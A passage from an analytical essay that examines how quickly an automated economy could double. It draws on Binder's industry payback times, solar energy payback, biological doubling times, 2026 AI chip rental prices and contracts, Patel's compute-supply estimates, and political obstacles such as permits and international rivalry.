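Growth would also speed up as manufacturers gained experience. Davidson and Hadshar estimate from price trends in other industries that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If the growth rate doubled after three doublings, and those took a year each, the next three would take six months each.

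### Which industry sets the pace

The fourth part of the series gives physical payback times for individual industries. Each is how long an industry must run to make as much of its own product as was used to build its plant, including what its suppliers used. For electricity, this includes the power used to make the steel and concrete for a new power station.

Computing has the shortest payback time of the industries Binder lists, at ten days (0.028 years). Steel takes 18 days, machine tools 29, electricity 30, and oil and gas extraction 41. If solar panels replace fossil fuels, electricity's payback time rises to 1.57 years.

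An industry's payback time limits the growth of every industry that depends on it. With solar power, electricity alone limits growth to 0.64 a year, and the limit for the whole economy is 0.48, a doubling time of 17 months. Even chips that repaid themselves in an hour would barely raise that limit. With today's energy sources, the limit for the whole economy is 1.15 a year, a doubling time of seven months. This limit reflects how much the industries need from one another, as the workshop needs steel, rather than any single industry's payback time. Even free energy would raise it only to about 1.5.

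The ten-day figure for computing reflects how little computing goes into building a data centre. It does not measure how quickly anyone could build another chip factory, a question that led to the main dispute under Binder's first post. One commenter argued that advanced chipmaking could be the main bottleneck because it is extremely complex and new equipment takes a long time to arrive. Even if it did not hold back the first doubling, it might hold back the fourth.

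Binder, posting as djbinder, replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, even under pessimistic cost assumptions, and that investors could make up for long delays by building more chip factories at once. But he said that he had not studied the question in detail, and that one of his broader industry categories might contain a hidden bottleneck.

His answer is convincing about cost but not about speed. The tenfold cost test shows that society could afford very expensive chips, but not that more spending could quickly increase the supply of ASML's machines, the only ones that print advanced chips. Input-output tables treat an industry as always able to expand in proportion to its inputs, so they would miss a shortage caused by one supplier or scarce know-how. Older kinds of chips, which are easier to make, could relieve such a shortage if AI ran well enough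 on them.

### Energy payback and living things

The energy payback time of a solar panel is the time it takes to generate as much energy as was used to make it. This is an important check on doubling times because energy is the most likely limit on growth in an economy without fossil fuels. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that the energy payback time is already under a year for the leading types of panel, and about eight months for thin-film panels in equatorial deserts.

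Fast expansion makes these figures worse, because the energy and money spent building panel factories have to be recovered in about a year instead of five or ten. Shulman expected another tenfold improvement in solar technology to more than make up for this, and thought the energy supply could eventually double every month.

Binder tests a similar idea by designing a solar system to grow as fast as possible. Its panels are thin plastic films rolled out on the ground and built to last one year instead of 25, with batteries made mostly of iron ore. The system would take about ten days to generate the energy needed to make it, including 1,000 kilometres of power lines. After accounting for the factories that make it and the time needed to build them, Binder finds that the system could double in 16 days at best.

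The design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody mass-produces yet and a battery catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. It shows only how fast the energy supply could grow. Binder thinks vehicles, robots and chips may take longer to reproduce because their supply chains are more complex.

Shulman also cited biology as evidence that machines could multiply quickly. Cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, can double in as little as 12 hours, and duckweed, a small floating plant, in a couple of days. Fruit flies, which have bodies, senses and small brains, can multiply a hundredfold in a few weeks. Wiblin objected that larger and more complex organisms reproduce more slowly. Mice might take a couple of months to double, and human populations grow by perhaps 4% a year at their fastest. A machine economy, with its thousands of materials and parts, might therefore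 take years to double.

Shulman agreed that the trend is real but thought it had other causes. Large animals in the wild spend much of their energy finding food. When farmers provide unlimited food, chickens bred for meat grow far larger within six weeks than a wild adult. People also need many years to learn what adults know, while a new computer can receive a copy of a trained AI at once.

This reply addresses food and learning, but not the variety of parts. A chicken builds itself from feed that contains nearly everything it needs, and does not have to mine ore or make its own tools. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Shulman himself noted that the fastest doubling times need ideal conditions, and that the equipment to create those conditions might take longer to reproduce than the organisms. Living things show that physics allows complex systems to double in days, but the production data are a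 much better guide to the first generations of automated factories, which would be made of steel, concrete and silicon.

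## What today's markets and past build-outs show

Current rental prices show how long an AI chip takes to earn back its purchase price. In a 2026 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Dwarkesh Patel wrote that an H100 able to do a software engineer's job should rent for over $250,000 a year, which is 15 times the price on the spot market, where customers rent chips at short notice. That implies a spot price of about $17,000 a year, or $1.90 an hour. At that rate, a $30,000 chip takes 22 months to earn back its price, ignoring running costs. At Binder's $53,000, which includes the chip's share of the data centre, it takes more than three years.

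GMI Cloud's *2026 Cost of Renting or Buying NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Data Centers* (2026) gives a purchase price of $25,000 to $40,000 and rents starting at $2 an hour, for a payback time of 17 to 27 months. GMI Cloud rents out chips, which gives it a reason to make buying look expensive, but its figures agree with Patel's.

### What chips earn at the end of 2026

Newer chips pay back faster. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report from early December, gives three indices of hourly rents for Nvidia's B200, which is more powerful than the H100. The market-data firm Ornn puts the rent at $8.92, up 40% in three months. S&P puts it at $8.24, and the research firm SemiAnalysis at $6.62, up 20%. Ornn calculates that a B200 earns back its purchase price in about nine months. At SemiAnalysis's rent, it would take about a year.

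Owners who want longer contracts have to accept much less income a year. In October Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said that a gigawatt of AI data centres costs about $50 billion to build and brings in about $40 billion a year. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared these figures with data-centre companies' disclosures and found that income on that scale comes with contracts of three to six months.

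| Contract | Yearly income per gigawatt | Time to recover $50 billion, before running costs |
|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave, three to six months | About $40 billion | 15 months |
| IREN, three years | Over $20 billion | Under 2.5 years |
| IREN with Nvidia, five years | $18.2–18.7 billion | 2.7 years |
| Nscale's average, five years | $13.5 billion | 3.7 years |
| IREN with Microsoft, five years | $9.7 billion | 5.2 years |

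The five-year contracts suggest that sellers are not confident chips will soon rent for $100 an hour, since a company that was would not commit its chips for five years at these prices. But sellers may have signed them to satisfy lenders, who like steady income, and some may have signed when rents were lower. According to Сизов, the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner recently told his backers that chips would rent for hundreds of dollars an hour as AI speeds up its own development. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees 'full-on superintelligence in 2028'* (Dina, 2026) reports that his fund had lost 65% in the third quarter. That loss shows how risky it is to bet on the timing, but he could still be right about where rents will end up.

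We can't test Shulman's conditional claim against today's chip rents, because today's AI can do only parts of most jobs. A chip that earns $9 an hour now might earn $100 once it can run AI that does all of a professional's work. Today's markets are more useful for showing who gains when chips are scarce and how quickly manufacturers respond.

### Who would collect the return

Shulman's 12.5-day payback combines future wages with today's chip price. Patel thinks users would compete for the limited supply of chips and bid up the rent towards the value of the work. His annual rent of $250,000 is roughly what a full-time engineer earns at $120 an hour. At that rent, a $30,000 chip would pay for itself in 44 days, but nobody would sell it for $30,000. If purchase prices also rose fifteenfold, to $450,000, payback would take 22 months, the same as now. The windfall would go to chipmakers and the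 companies that already owned chips.

There are signs of this already. Patel reports that spot rents for AI chips rose by more than 40% between February and the time of his essay. Google was reportedly paying SpaceX $900 million a month for 110,000 advanced chips, or about $11 an hour each, roughly twice the spot price. Patel attributes the premium to AI companies' need for secure computing on a large scale.

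A reader of the Dwarkesh Podcast essay objected that Patel had confused value with price. A chip may do $250,000 worth of work, but if several AI companies offer the same work, competition pushes the price down and their customers keep the difference. The reader compared this with Bitcoin mining, where the network pays out a fixed amount of new coins however many machines compete for them, so extra machines only reduce what each one earns. When machines were scarce, much of the profit went to their manufacturers.

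Patel's prediction and this objection are compatible. In a shortage, rent settles at the value of the least valuable job that still gets a chip, so it would reach $250,000 only if there were at least as many jobs worth that much as chips to do them. Patel expects low-value uses, such as short AI videos, to disappear as rents rise. He also argues that millions of AI engineers need not push down the value of engineering, since skilled immigration generally doesn't lower wages in the long run. But immigrants, unlike AI engineers, spend their wages and can't be copied a million times. Another reader's guess, that rent might start at $250,000 and fall to $50,000 as AI took over the work, seems more plausible. At $50,000, a $30,000 chip would pay for itself in about seven months.

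Patel expects computing to become cheap again once robots can turn sand and copper into computers. The price of a chip would then fall towards the cost of its materials and tools. The relevant payback time would be physical, which buyers can't shorten by bidding against each other.

Expensive computing is also a problem for the companies that use it. *‘The cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees’* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, describing his own team's costs in April 2026. His team does AI research and needs computing for its experiments, so his remark doesn't compare a person and an AI doing the same task, although it is often cited as evidence that AI costs more than the people it might replace. The article also cites a 2024 MIT study that does make this comparison. The study found that automation would save money in only 23% of jobs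 that rely mainly on vision, but it is too old to be a good guide to current models.

The recent figures in Сизов are more worrying for quick returns. The price per token of AI output has fallen while chip rents have risen, so companies that rent chips to run AI models must sell more output to break even. Yet growth in token use has slowed, and some measures show spending levelling off. If these trends continued, rents would have to fall.

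### How fast the supply grows

Patel estimates that the leading AI companies' computing power triples every year, and he divides this growth into three parts:

- better chips, which multiply computing power by 1.4
- new chip factories, which multiply it by 1.2
- AI's rising share of advanced chip production, which multiplies it by 1.8

Together these increase computing power 3.0-fold a year, doubling it in under eight months. But AI can't keep taking capacity from phones and other devices. Patel thinks it uses 60% of the output of N3, one of TSMC's most advanced processes, and will use 86% by the end of 2027, a share only 1.4 times as large. Once the share stops rising, computing power would grow 1.7-fold a year and double in about 16 months. New factories are the part of this growth closest to Shulman's idea of an industry reproducing itself. They add 20% a year, which doubles capacity in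 under four years. Patel expects the supply of the machines that print advanced chips to limit factory construction until at least 2030. He allowed himself only two hours to write the essay and doesn't show how he reached these figures, so they are rough.

Shulman told 80,000 Hours that TSMC and ASML grow far more slowly than they could because they fear that demand will fall after they have built the capacity and hired the staff. Training those staff also takes time. Both obstacles would shrink if AI supplied the expertise and the returns were enormous. He notes that some makers of complex products have expanded by 30% or 50% a year for many years. But a company growing 50% a year still takes 20 months to double in size, so Shulman's argument requires chipmakers to grow considerably faster than the companies he cites.

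The autumn of 2026 showed why chipmakers are cautious. In September, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reported that the supply of chips for rent had "gone to zero". By late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that Anthropic was handing back chips and that SpaceX had cut its hourly rent for chips of the B200's generation from $15.50 to about $11. Brokers quoted in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* said that some AI start-ups were quietly renting out their spare servers.

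The rental indices still show higher prices than three months earlier, apart from one small dip after new limits on Chinese customers' remote access to chips. SpaceX's reduced rent is still above all three indices, so the cut may only have lowered an unusually high price. But demand can evidently shift within two months, while a chip factory takes years to build. Nvidia has taken on some of the risk by setting aside up to $118 billion to support data-centre customers. It has also promised to buy up to $32 billion of computing from some of them if they can't earn enough.

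### Two of Shulman's forecasts

In 2023 TSMC said that AI chips brought in 6% of its revenue and that it expected the share to reach the teens within five years. Shulman predicted in 2024 that the share would rise further than that, and Patel's estimate for TSMC's N3 process suggests that Shulman was right. The estimate is of AI's share of N3 output, not of TSMC's revenue, but if N3 brought in a third of that revenue, AI chips made on N3 alone would account for about 20% of it.

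Shulman also predicted that each doubling of computing power, which had historically come with a fifth of a doubling in revenue, would come to bring a full doubling or more. Patel says that Anthropic's revenue has been growing tenfold a year while its computing power has tripled. Tenfold growth is 3.3 doublings and threefold growth is 1.6, so each doubling of computing power came with about two doublings of revenue.

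Most of the revenue growth beyond one doubling for each doubling of computing comes from higher margins. Patel estimates Anthropic kept 40% of its revenue after computing costs in 2025, and probably keeps over 80% now on its Fable model. Its computing costs would have fallen from 60% of revenue to 20%, so each dollar spent on computing would bring in three times as much revenue. Without that change, revenue would have grown about 3.3-fold, or 1.1 doublings for each doubling of computing. A lab's margin depends on how far it is ahead of its rivals, so part of Anthropic's growth may have come at their expense.

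If the number of chips doubles and the rent per chip stays the same, total rental income also doubles, which meets Shulman's threshold of one. In 2026 rents rose while the supply of AI chips was growing fast, so the AI chip market as a whole probably passed that threshold. The figure for the entire computer industry is probably lower, because AI took some chips from other products. The change is in the direction Shulman predicted, though a single year of shortage is a short test.

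### Robots and converted car factories

The robot estimates can't be checked against market prices in the same way. Shulman told the Dwarkesh Podcast that even Elon Musk's promised humanoid, priced in the tens of thousands of dollars, might arrive much later than Musk had said. Shulman's proposal to convert the car industry is easier to check.

The car industry's output matches a billion robots a year in weight but not in cost. Sixty million cars of 1.5 tonnes each weigh 90 million tonnes, as much as a billion robots of 90 kilograms. The industry's yearly revenue is about $2 trillion, which would be only $2,000 per robot. Shulman acknowledges that cars are worth "somewhat less" per kilogram than high-end robots, but at $50,000 a robot the difference is about 25-fold. Two trillion dollars a year would pay for 40 million robots at that price, or 400 million if costs fell to the $5,000 he hopes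 for. Forty million would still be roughly a hundred times the world's current yearly output of industrial robots. Making a billion a year would require a far larger industry than today's carmakers, with many more factories for motors, gears and hands.

Shulman's precedent is the Second World War, when American factories switched from civilian goods to weapons over several years. He thinks AI could speed up such a switch by giving every worker expert guidance. The war shows that factories can change products on a huge scale when a government will buy everything they make. But converting a factory moves capacity from one use to another, and a country can do it only once. After that, growth depends on building new factories. Wartime factories also made weapons that people already knew how to design, whereas nobody has yet built a robot that can replace a factory worker in every task. The several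 years that the wartime switch took are closer to Binder's estimate of four years for the first doubling than to a doubling time of under a year.

### Permits, nuclear power and rivalry

Governments can also stop investments that would be very profitable. Shulman gave 80,000 Hours the example of New York and San Francisco, where building restrictions have pushed house prices to several times the cost of construction. He also thinks nuclear power is much safer than fossil fuels and could have been cheap. But safety rules made it too expensive to compete in most countries, and Germany and Japan turned against it even after building plants. For data centres, Brookings' *Is there an AI bubble* lists electricity supply, permits, local opposition and a shortage of electricians, plumbers and construction workers as possible causes of long delays.

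Shulman replies that an automated economy needs only a few places willing to host it. France built plenty of nuclear power but couldn't supply the rest of the world with cheap electricity, so most of the potential benefit was lost. A country that welcomed robot factories, by contrast, could keep expanding at home, then with its trading partners, and eventually at sea and in space. He suggests the United Arab Emirates as a possible host, since it built up Dubai by making it attractive to investors. He expects American voters would demand the same if the Emirates' income rose a hundredfold while America held back.

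Military rivalry would add to the pressure. Every major power either built nuclear weapons or relied on an ally that had them, whereas no country risked defeat by having too few nuclear power stations. Shulman thinks an automated economy would have some of the strategic importance of nuclear weapons, along with far larger economic benefits than nuclear power ever offered.

The argument about rivalry is more convincing than the one about permissive countries. A country that wanted to host the new economy would need advanced chips, whose supply a few governments can restrict and already do. Сизов cites a forecast by bank researchers that the new limits on supplying data centres with Chinese users could cost Nvidia up to $66 billion in sales next year. Rivalry therefore gives the leading powers reason both to build quickly and to stop others from building. The Emirates could become a centre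 of robot manufacturing only if the countries that control the chip supply allowed it.

Wiblin suggested that people might choose to slow down after a few doublings, when they would be far richer, have more to lose, and perhaps have better technology for checking that other countries were keeping their promises. Shulman agreed that growth at full speed would be too fast for politics. He compared it to a British prime minister who took office in 1800 still being in power today because the next election hadn't come round. He sees fear of falling behind a rival as one of the biggest obstacles to an agreement. Governments that want the option of slowing down would also need to prepare years ahead. For example, negotiating and testing a system to track where AI chips are could take longer than the crucial phase of AI development. If the first doubling took about four years, as Binder's model suggests,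 governments would have roughly one electoral term to respond to the industrial growth itself.
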